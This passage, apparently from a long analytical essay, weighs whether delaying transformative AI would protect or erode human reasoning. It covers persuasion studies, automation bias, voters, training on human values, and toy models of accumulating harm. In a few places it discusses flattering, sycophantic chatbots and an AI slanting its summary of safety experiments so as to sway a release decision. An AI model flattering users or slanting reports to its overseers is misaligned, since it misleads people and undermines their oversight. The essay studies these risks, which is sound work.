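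These self-reported figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it influences the staff. An engineer may let Claude write a thousand lines of code without adopting any of its opinions. But someone who asks it to summarise fifty experiments lets it choose which results to mention. If the experiments test whether a new model is safe, a slanted summary could affect the decision to release it.

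### Whether expertise protects people

The earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested experts only as persuaders, not how easily chatbots could change the experts' own minds.

There is better evidence on whether experts follow bad advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced.

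More encouragingly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had better-calibrated trust in an algorithm than members of the public did. The experiment compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use it in combat, but the experiment can't show that the teaching caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more careful ones.

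Such findings may disagree partly because the studies used different participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) and four without. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. The bias was also much weaker in the other studies that gave experts familiar tasks. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, so the workers had little reason to check the advice.

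People are also somewhat harder to persuade when they know an AI is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with chatbots that tried to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively, reduced the change in beliefs by about 48%. Laboratory staff already know this, so they may resist an openly political chatbot better than most people. But in the experiments described earlier, telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not protect them. A warning may help people more when they are weighing someone else's arguments than when they are writing with an assistant's suggestions.

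Ordinary advice from AI may also improve decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of economic and social decisions. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, but more sycophantic AI moved them less. People who used AI more often in daily life moved more. If builders respond similarly, heavy use may make them more willing to reconsider. Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, though, since that leaning may be right.

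Expertise probably protects builders best in familiar work, where they can tell whether an answer is good. But the decisions that matter most here, such as what goals to give a new kind of system, will be unfamiliar to everyone. Better AI may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on automated advice more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

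Too little trust can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's computer system correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Builders who ignored AI altogether after a few bad answers might miss a correct warning.

### Voters

People can affect transformative AI by electing governments that regulate, fund or ban it. People in Britain increasingly use AI as a source of political information, according to LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026), which describes a survey of over 2,000 adults. Some may also ask it how to vote. Before Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers gave voter profiles to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. For profiles with left-leaning policy positions, the models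 overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). The researchers attribute this largely to which information the models could find online. Because the experiment used profiles, it doesn't show whether real voters would have followed the advice.

Even if they did, the effect on policy would depend on how close the vote was. Suppose 51% of voters support compulsory safety tests for AI, and slanted chatbots persuade 3% of all voters to switch from supporting the tests to opposing them. Support would fall to 48%, and the supporters would lose their majority. If 70% had supported the tests, the same shift would still leave 67% in favour.

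It is harder to show that public opinion about AI changes AI policy. Politicians follow voters but also persuade them, so a match between opinion and policy doesn't show which came first. Voters also choose between parties on many issues at once, so someone who wants strict rules on AI may still vote mainly on taxes. Parliamentary use of AI is a small example. In a survey that Suvanto and colleagues cite, nearly half of British respondents did not support legislators using AI assistants, yet AI writing in parliamentary texts has kept increasing. People probably have little influence over a practice that nobody discloses and that doesn't decide elections. They may have more influence over a law that gets months of news coverage, but they would still be reacting to options that legislators chose.

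### A generation raised with chatbots

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when people born in 2004 were about 18 and people born in 2010 were about 12. The table gives the first year in which each group could reach some typical positions. The ages assumed for each position are rough, and ambitious people at young companies sometimes get there much earlier.

| Post | Assumed age | Born in 2004 | Born in 2010 | Delay needed for the 2010 group |
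|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher or political aide | 22 | 2026 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Leader of a research team | 30 | 2034 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Head of a laboratory | 40 | 2044 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Minister or senior legislator | 55 | 2059 | 2065 | 35 years |

The last column assumes that transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2030. In general, the delay needed is *b* + *a* − *T*, where *b* is the year of birth, *a* is the age at which people reach the post and *T* is the year transformative AI would otherwise arrive. If *T* were 2035, each figure would fall by five years, and the 2010 group could hold junior posts without a delay.

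A delay of a year or two would therefore put almost nobody who had chatbots as a child into a senior post. But junior staff can influence decisions long before they run anything, because they choose what their bosses read. People who met chatbots at university are already doing this. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Sydney Broome, a 22-year-old congressional press secretary who was still at college when ChatGPT appeared. She says AI saves her three or four hours a week, while the congressman she works for doesn't use it at all. Early use doesn't always make people careless with AI. Broome will use Claude to find a journalist's address, but won't use it to write anything in the congressman's name.

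The speed of change also depends on how quickly an organisation hires. If 5% of a ministry's posts pass to people raised with chatbots each year, they will hold about 10% of them after two years and 40% after ten. If a laboratory grew by 30% a year, lost nobody and hired only such people, they would make up 41% of its staff after two years. Real laboratories also hire older people, so 41% is an upper limit for that rate of growth.

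AI laboratories don't hire at random. Even if most teenagers have tried AI companions, the few who later build transformative AI may have used AI very differently from their classmates. Laboratories may prefer people who can program without help, which would tend to exclude those whose skills have declined. They may also attract people who are unusually fond of AI or trust it too much. The West Point experiment doesn't settle whether people who grow up with AI handle it better, because it compared cadets with members of the public of about the same age.

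### How a model learns the values of its time

People can also influence transformative AI without voting or working on it, because developers train models on human writing and judgements. The values of a given time can enter a model in four steps:

1. A developer trains the model to predict a huge amount of text. The model learns which moral claims people usually make, which they take for granted and which they argue about.
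2. People compare answers to train a preference model, as described earlier. If they pick answers that fit their values, the preference model learns to favour those values.
3. The developer writes principles, such as an instruction to avoid serious harm. A language model then criticises and rewrites answers to fit the principles, or judges which of two answers fits them better.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to give answers that do well by these standards.

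Training on the comparisons can amplify a small change in people's values, just as it can amplify a mild preference for flattery. Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to give a strict or a lenient answer to a moral question before training, and *β* in the training rule described earlier is 0.1. If 45% of the people comparing answers prefer the lenient one, the trained chatbot will give it 12% of the time, but if 55% prefer it, the chatbot will give it 88% of the time. Real training covers many questions at once, so the effect would rarely be this simple, but a model's moral answers can change faster than the values of the people it learns from.

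Written principles are more stable because a few people write them and can leave them unchanged for years. But their effect can still change, because the model learns what the words mean from its training text. If people gradually started to call any upsetting disagreement "harm", a model trained on their writing might avoid disagreement, even though nobody had edited the instruction to avoid harm.

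After a delay, developers would have more text from people who had lived with chatbots, including text that chatbots had partly written. They could protect against value corruption by keeping some older text and older human comparisons of answers, and checking new models against them. But this would also make it harder for a model to learn from moral progress, just as checking a model against the views of 1800 would. Developers also decide who compares answers and what instructions those people receive. If they rely on a small group of trained raters, changes in the public's values will reach the model more slowly than if they train on ratings from millions of users.

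### If a small group decides

How much the public matters depends partly on how many people have to agree. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* distinguishes between futures where a good outcome requires everyone to reason better and futures where only the people who already think most clearly need to.

Suppose twenty people at a laboratory and in government make the main decisions. They have the best models and plenty of staff to check facts, while the public relies on flattering chatbots and feeds full of angry posts. The tools those twenty people use then matter a great deal, and the public's beliefs about AI have little direct effect. If all twenty consult the same model, they may share its mistakes and take their agreement as a sign that they are right. AlgorithmWatch raises this concern about officials, who may appear to agree because they asked chatbots similar questions.

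AI could also widen the gap between the group and everyone else. In the mathematical model in Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026), AI gives better-informed people more informative and less politically slanted advice. Forethought considers the possibility that elites keep good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused indefinitely. It also considers the possibility that the elites' own reasoning declines because their AI systems learn from the same polluted public information. It doesn't know which is more likely.

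Good information wouldn't give the group good values. If its members wanted to keep power for themselves, knowing more would help them keep it. The public's reasoning would still matter as a check on the group, because confused people are less likely to notice what it is doing or agree on how to stop it.

### If broad agreement is needed

Some decisions about AI need much wider support. Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait by itself, but the Sanders–Casar bill needs majorities in Congress, and a long ban would have to survive several elections. In such cases, ordinary voters' reasoning can decide the outcome, and experts' knowledge is of limited use if most people don't believe them.

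But a government that needs public agreement may try to manufacture it. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who can pay to change public opinion. If AI makes persuasion cheap, they no longer have to treat opinion as a fixed limit. Because they don't know which policies they will want later, they benefit from keeping opinion close to evenly divided, so that a small push can change which side has the majority. Broad agreement would then give the public less control than it seems to, because the elites would have chosen which side won.

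The importance of each kind of AI influence therefore depends on who has to agree:

| Influence | If a small group decides | If broad agreement is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbots | Matter mainly if the group's own assistants have a slant | Can decide a close vote |
| Recommender systems | Matter little, unless the group gets its news from them | Influence which issues voters care about |
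| Companions and flattery | Flattery is dangerous if nobody else contradicts the group | Can make compromise harder across society |
| Thinking and writing with AI | Lost skill leaves the group unable to check AI's work | Lost skill makes voters easier to mislead |
| Shared knowledge and ideas | One model can give the whole group the same blind spot | People may stop correcting widespread errors |
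| Tools for finding the truth | Can help even if only a few people use them | Need wide use and trust from opposing sides |

Slanted feeds can do more or less harm to a decision than relying on AI for analysis, depending on how much influence insiders have over it. Suppose that relying on AI lowers the quality of insiders' judgement by 6 points and the public's by 3, while slanted feeds lower insiders' by 1 and the public's by 10. If insiders have 90% of the influence and the public has the rest, relying on AI lowers the quality of the decision by 5.7 points and the feeds lower it by 1.9. If insiders have only 20%, relying on AI lowers it by 3.6 points and the feeds lower it by 8.2.

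Averaging across experts and the public is misleading when either group can block the other. A treaty that needs both expert drafting and public consent fails if the public rejects an excellent draft, or if it enthusiastically supports one that leaves out the most dangerous systems.

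## How the effects change with the length of the delay

Whether a delay helps depends on how the people who build transformative AI after it compare with the people who would have built it sooner, not just with people today. Without the delay, people would also have changed by the time they built it, probably under the influence of stronger systems. So a delay could leave transformative AI in better hands even if chatbots and feeds make people's values and reasoning worse every year. Bostrom makes a similar point about deaths. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery instead of the usual Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation still has the disease.

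### Builders in a faster transition

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a fast transition to harm people's reasoning. Technology might change so quickly that even the best AI tools couldn't help people understand events. Crises and fear could make it harder to think clearly. Catchy ideas might more often spread at the expense of true ones once AI systems write and pass on most of what people read. People and institutions would also have less time to adjust to each new system. But faster progress could make people richer and healthier and give them more time to think, and it would bring better tools for reasoning sooner.

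The people who build transformative AI after a delay still have to live through the transition, and they will already have spent extra years with weaker AI. If those extra years do harm, the delay leaves people better off only if it also makes the transition less harmful, for instance by giving schools, regulators and users time to prepare. How much less harmful the transition has to be depends on how long AI's effects last.

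### A simple model of accumulation

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Let *S*(*t*) be the harm to people's values and reasoning that has built up after *t* years, and *h* the harm that another year of AI use adds. The yearly persistence, *r*, is the share of existing harm that remains a year later. Then

*S*(*t* + 1) = *rS*(*t*) + *h*.

In this example, harm starts at zero and AI adds one unit each year (*h* = 1). If half the harm fades each year (*r* = 0.5), harm is 1.5 after a two-year delay and about 2.0 after a ten-year delay. If only 5% fades each year (*r* = 0.95), harm is 1.95 after two years and 8.0 after ten. The length of the delay makes little difference in the first case because harm soon reaches a plateau, where the amount that fades each year equals the amount AI adds. The plateau is *h*/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 20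 when *r* is 0.95.

Society has already lived with AI for some time, so it doesn't start from zero. If the harm now stands at *S*₀, a delay of *T* years adds

(*h*/(1 − *r*) − *S*₀) × (1 − *r*ᵀ).

The first bracket is the gap between the present harm and the plateau, and the second is the share of that gap that the delay closes. If the harm has already reached the plateau, more years add nothing. ChatGPT appeared almost four years ago, and after four years of steady use, harm that fades quickly (*r* = 0.5) would be at 94% of its plateau. Harm that lasts (*r* = 0.95) would be at only 19%, with most of the increase still to come.

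The harm added each year could also fall during the delay as people adapt, or rise as more of them use AI. It would be negative if AI improved people's reasoning. The table shows the total harm after two and ten years if it starts at zero.

| Yearly addition (*h*) | 2 years, *r* = 0.5 | 10 years, *r* = 0.5 | 2 years, *r* = 0.95 | 10 years, *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 8.0 |
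| Starts at 1 and falls by 30% a year | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.3 |
| Starts at 1 and rises by 10% a year | 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.05 | 13.3 |
| Stays at −1 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.95 | −8.0 |
| Is 1 for three years, then −1 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 1.95 | −4.0 |

A longer delay can therefore do less harm than a shorter one. If people adapt and the effects fade quickly, a ten-year delay leaves much less harm than a two-year one, because most of the harm comes early and has faded by the end. The last row could describe a delay in which good tools for reasoning catch on after three years. In that case, the improvement outweighs the early harm by the sixth year even if the effects last, but a two-year delay would end before the improvement began.

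The same model shows how much a delay has to reduce the harm from the transition to leave people better off. Suppose the transition lasts two years and stronger systems add 3 units of harm a year. Without a delay, people end up with 4.5 units if *r* is 0.5 and 5.85 if *r* is 0.95. A two-year delay with *h* at 1 would raise these totals by 0.4 and 1.8 if preparation had no effect. To outweigh that increase, preparation would have to cut the harm that the transition adds by more than 8% in the first case, or 30% in the second.

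With a ten-year delay, preparation has to cut that harm by 11% if *r* is 0.5, and by 124% if *r* is 0.95. A cut of more than 100% is possible only if the transition improves people, so a ten-year delay is too long if effects last and nobody adapts during it. A delay of a year or two is much easier to defend, because even long-lasting effects have little time to build up.

### How long the effects last

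Nobody has followed chatbot users for long enough to measure *r* well, but it looks low for single political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would remain after a year, so *r* would be close to zero and a long delay would do hardly more harm than a short one. The longer follow-up described earlier suggests that the fading slows after the first month, but *r* would still be low.

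Improvements fade too. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Afterwards, the first group felt warmer towards Republicans than the second, but most of the difference was gone a week later. What remained was concentrated among the more extreme partisans. According to the paper, conversations between people from opposing parties have also had only temporary effects, which disappeared within three months.

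However, over a long delay, a small permanent part of an effect could matter more than a large part that fades quickly. Suppose each year of AI use adds 1 unit of harm, of which 85% disappears within a year and 15% is permanent. The harm would be 1.15 units after two years and 2.35 after ten, and it would keep rising by 0.15 units a year. Researchers who followed up after one year could not distinguish this from an effect that keeps fading at the same rate. They would have to contact the same people again a year or two later.

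How long the effects last also depends on the outcome measured. Teng and colleagues found that their chatbot still affected people's moral judgements after two weeks, but its overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts had disappeared by then. For comparison, they note that people who adjust their views to match a group usually drift back within about three days.

Some effects might grow with time. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people argued about politics with an AI system's help. Arguing for their own side seemed to soften their attitudes towards opponents immediately. Coming up with arguments against their own side may have made them better at seeing the other perspective, an effect that appeared only later but lasted longer. The follow-up was small and exploratory, and quality checks had already removed 27% of the completed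 responses from the first session. If the pattern is real, opinions that people pick up while writing with a biased assistant could last longer than opinions a chatbot argues for, because the writers partly produce the arguments themselves.

All of this concerns what remains after people stop using AI, but most people wouldn't stop during a delay. An effect that fades within a month can still be present at the end of a ten-year delay if people renew it every day. But if it is no larger after ten years than after one, the longer delay hasn't made it worse. To find out whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, researchers have to measure people between conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for this from participants who discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same language model over four weeks and reported how persuasive each session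 was. Four weeks is long enough to show whether a second conversation adds to the effect of the first, but too short to show whether effects keep accumulating over years.

The month-long trials described earlier suggest that *h* can move in either direction. Friendly chatbots lifted people's mood less as the month went on, but it took repeated conversations for them to make people more inclined to think AI is conscious. In the experiments on feeds, six months of less hostile content had no more effect than ten days. So anyone predicting what a delay would do should estimate *h* and *r* separately for each effect, since a single value of either for all of them would be misleading.

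### Adapting to print, radio and the internet

Past media give a rough idea of how long societies take to adapt to a new medium. Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s, and European printers soon produced religious propaganda and a manual for witch-hunters as well as scholarship. The first scientific journals, which gave researchers a regular way to report and correct findings, did not appear until 1665.

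Radio regulation came faster. Hundreds of American stations opened in the early 1920s, and Congress created a regulator in 1927. In 1949 its successor, the FCC, adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, so a society can also undo its adaptations. In Germany, the Nazi government prevented a similar adaptation by taking over radio in 1933 and broadcasting propaganda until it lost the war.

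On the internet, Twitter opened in 2006 and took almost fifteen years to start testing the system that became Community Notes.

These are only a few cases, and none of them shows how much harm people avoided by adapting. But they suggest that new institutions take decades to develop, so a delay of a year or two would let people start adapting but not finish. Smaller changes are quicker. A developer can withdraw a flattering model within days, and a school can change its exams within a year.

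Adaptation also has to carry over to later systems to soften the transition. Learning that a particular chatbot invents references may not help much with a later one that makes subtler mistakes. But the habit of checking important claims against an independent source would probably still be useful, and so would a regulator with trained staff and the power to inspect AI companies.

### When reasoning gets better or worse by itself

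So far *r* has been below 1, so a change shrinks unless something renews it. Forethought thinks that changes in a society's reasoning may grow instead. People who reason well can tell which tools and sources to trust, which helps them reason even better. People who reason badly may choose tools that make them worse. Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good reasoning reinforcing itself. Cults reinforce bad reasoning when they cut members off from relatives who might question the group. Scientology has even treated psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy against it.

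AI could strengthen this pattern in two ways. The feedback loop between models and their training text, described earlier, can reproduce accurate statements as well as errors. Early systems also shape what users expect. If people get used to chatbots that admit uncertainty, they may reject ones that don't, which would give developers a reason to supply more that do. If people get used to flattery, developers could instead supply more chatbots that flatter them.

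In the accumulation model, effects reinforce themselves when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.1, a unit of harm from the first year of a ten-year delay would grow to 2.4 units by the end, whereas if *r* is 0.5, it would shrink to 0.002. So if a society's reasoning reinforces itself, the first years largely determine the direction of change. If effects fade, the AI that people use just before the transition matters far more than anything they used at the start.

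Some forces counteract these changes. Improving a society's reasoning takes effort, and people see less need for it when things are going well. Making it worse takes willing helpers, and the more a government or company distorts the truth, the more opposition it provokes. People also adapt. Liars get subtler when detection improves, and the public looks for new ways to check claims when it stops trusting the old ones. There are also limits to how far beliefs can shift, because events contradict some of them and people can hear what is said in other countries.

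Forethought argues that AI could weaken these forces. Automated propaganda needs few willing helpers, and AI may change what people read faster than they can adapt. People may also find it harder to hear from outsiders if everyone gets their information through a personal AI system.

Forethought also suggests that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. In its example, employees each rely on a closed AI filter bubble, and their organisation gets a distorted picture of the world without ever having decided to use such tools. Regulators could easily be too slow to prevent this. But some improvements are hard to undermine. If readers can trace every claim to its source, politicians may learn to use subtler language but will still struggle to fake the source.

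This argument explains how early AI could have lasting effects even though persuasion fades in experiments. A person may forget a false claim within a month, but a closed newspaper or a model that has learned the claim doesn't recover in the same way. But Forethought's historical examples don't show how often societies with bad reasoning have recovered. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden claims more cautiously that a society's reasoning might stop correcting itself if it became bad enough, because people would no longer have the judgement to switch to better methods.

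If the argument is right, a delay is more harmful when society is already getting worse and more beneficial when it is improving. Slower progress would also help the self-correcting forces, because people would have longer to respond to each new kind of AI. This is a reason to work on honest chatbots and good fact-checking tools early in a delay, even if better versions will be possible later.

### Deliberation and competition

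Paul Christiano's distinction between deliberation and competition helps explain why extra time might not make people wiser. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. People who deliberate well change in ways they would choose, but competition pushes them to become whatever helps them win. It may also push them to rely on the first AI system available, before they have good reason to trust it.

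One way to protect deliberation is to pause competition while people think. Christiano considers this very difficult, because it would mean halting even economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He would prefer competition to continue without affecting the conclusions people reach. Two rivals could try this by agreeing to compete now and deliberate later, but years of competition would have changed them by then.

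AI that reliably does what its users intend could make decoupling much easier. It could earn them money and keep them safe while they took their time deciding what they valued. AI with the wrong goals could make things much worse, because people might have to give it power to keep up with their rivals, and it would then compete with them as well.

A race to build transformative AI intensifies competition when people most need to deliberate. Companies have less time to decide what values to give their systems, and governments may accept an AI system's advice because a rival already does. A delay could relieve some of this pressure, but during a training pause, companies would still use existing AI to compete for users' attention, and politicians would still use it to compete for votes. Such a delay would therefore give people more time to deliberate, but also more years of competition before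 they have AI that could shield them from it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much it improves the chance that transformative AI will do what people intend.

Even good AI might not shield deliberation completely. Rivals who learn from each other can also manipulate each other, and Christiano has no clean solution to this. One side may also gain much more power before they agree on anything. Both might promise to treat each other with respect while neither knows who will win, but the winner will have less reason to promise this afterwards. A delay before anyone has a decisive lead would give them more time to make such an agreement.

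Competition can also keep people reasoning well. Christiano accepts that a community with badly mistaken beliefs normally loses influence to groups with more accurate ones, and that this would stop happening if AI protected everyone's share of resources. Wei Dai worries that deliberation may have succeeded only because of such pressure. He points out that the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies copied them to compete. He thinks that without the right kind of competition, standards of reasoning might drift at random, as clothing fashions do.

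Their disagreement is partly about *r*. Christiano sees little evidence that societies permanently slide backwards, and guesses that failures of deliberation might lose about 20% of the future's potential value. Dai thinks the loss could easily exceed 50%, and asks what would make people abandon bad ideas they had talked themselves into. If random yearly changes have a typical size of 1 and half of each change fades every year, society will typically stay within about 1.2 of where it started, however long the delay. If nothing fades, the typical distance is about 1.4 after two years, 3.2 after ten and 10 after a hundred. Neither has measurements that would settle this. But even on Dai's view, drift is a much stronger objection to a delay of decades than to a two-year delay.

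### What differs between the kinds of delay

In a training pause, *h* could rise as use spreads, fall as people adapt, or become negative. In its essay on using AI to build tools for better reasoning, Forethought says many of these tools could probably run on current models. Model quality used to be the main obstacle, but a lack of serious work on the tools is now a large part of the problem. A training pause wouldn't prevent that work.

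A general slowdown reduces the final harm only if it slows adoption as well as research, which can spread the same exposure over more years. Suppose society would otherwise have had five years with *h* at 1, and a slowdown turns these into ten years with *h* at 0.5. The final harm falls from 1.9 to 1.0 if *r* is 0.5, and from 4.5 to 4.0 if *r* is 0.95, because more of the harm has time to fade. If only research slows and people use AI as much as before, they get ten years with *h* at 1, and the final harm rises to 2.0 if *r* is 0.5 and to 8.0 if *r* is 0.95.

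The effect of a deployment restriction depends on which products it covers. If it took existing chatbots off the market, *h* would fall to about zero for the public. After two years, 25% of the earlier harm would remain if *r* is 0.5, or 90% if *r* is 0.95. If it only held back new models, the public would be exposed about as much as in a training pause. Neither version would reduce laboratory staff's exposure, so a restriction protects voters better than it protects the small group that may make the main decisions.

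### Stopping now, stopping later or slowing down

The effects also depend on when the extra time comes. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of Forethought's work on improving the long-term future, one commenter argued for pausing as soon as possible. People could use the time to learn how to make AI better at philosophy, and to persuade AI companies to think about how their systems should handle moral uncertainty. The first human-level systems might then give critical moral advice rather than just telling people what they want to hear.

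Another commenter would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI was good enough to help with these problems. The first commenter replied that an early pause could make a later one easier by setting a precedent and creating the means to enforce a pause. AI might also become good at persuasion before philosophy, so waiting for its help could backfire. The second commenter thought an early pause could instead make people less willing to pause again if nothing useful came of it, and doubted that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved anything.

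Exposure is another reason to stop early. In the accumulation model, starting from zero harm, two years with the present systems add 1.5 or 1.95 units. Two years with stronger systems on public sale, at 3 units a year, would add three times as much harm and leave less time for it to fade before the main decisions.

This reason mostly disappears if the later pause comes before the strongest systems reach the public, as Bostrom recommends. He expects safety research to progress very quickly in the first weeks or months after researchers can study a finished AGI system, fairly quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause in many of his scenarios therefore lasts from a few months to a few years. The public would get little extra exposure in that time, but the people studying the new system would be working closely with the most persuasive AI yet built.

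Slowing down may prepare society better than stopping for the same total time, because people would meet each stronger system in turn and could find out which of their defences still worked. After a stop, they might face the sudden leap that Bostrom warns about. The commenter who favoured a later pause thought that a slowdown would help researchers in a similar way, by letting them deal with alignment problems as they arose. Stopping is better for work that needs time more than practice, such as training inspectors or passing a law, because the systems won't change before the work is finished.
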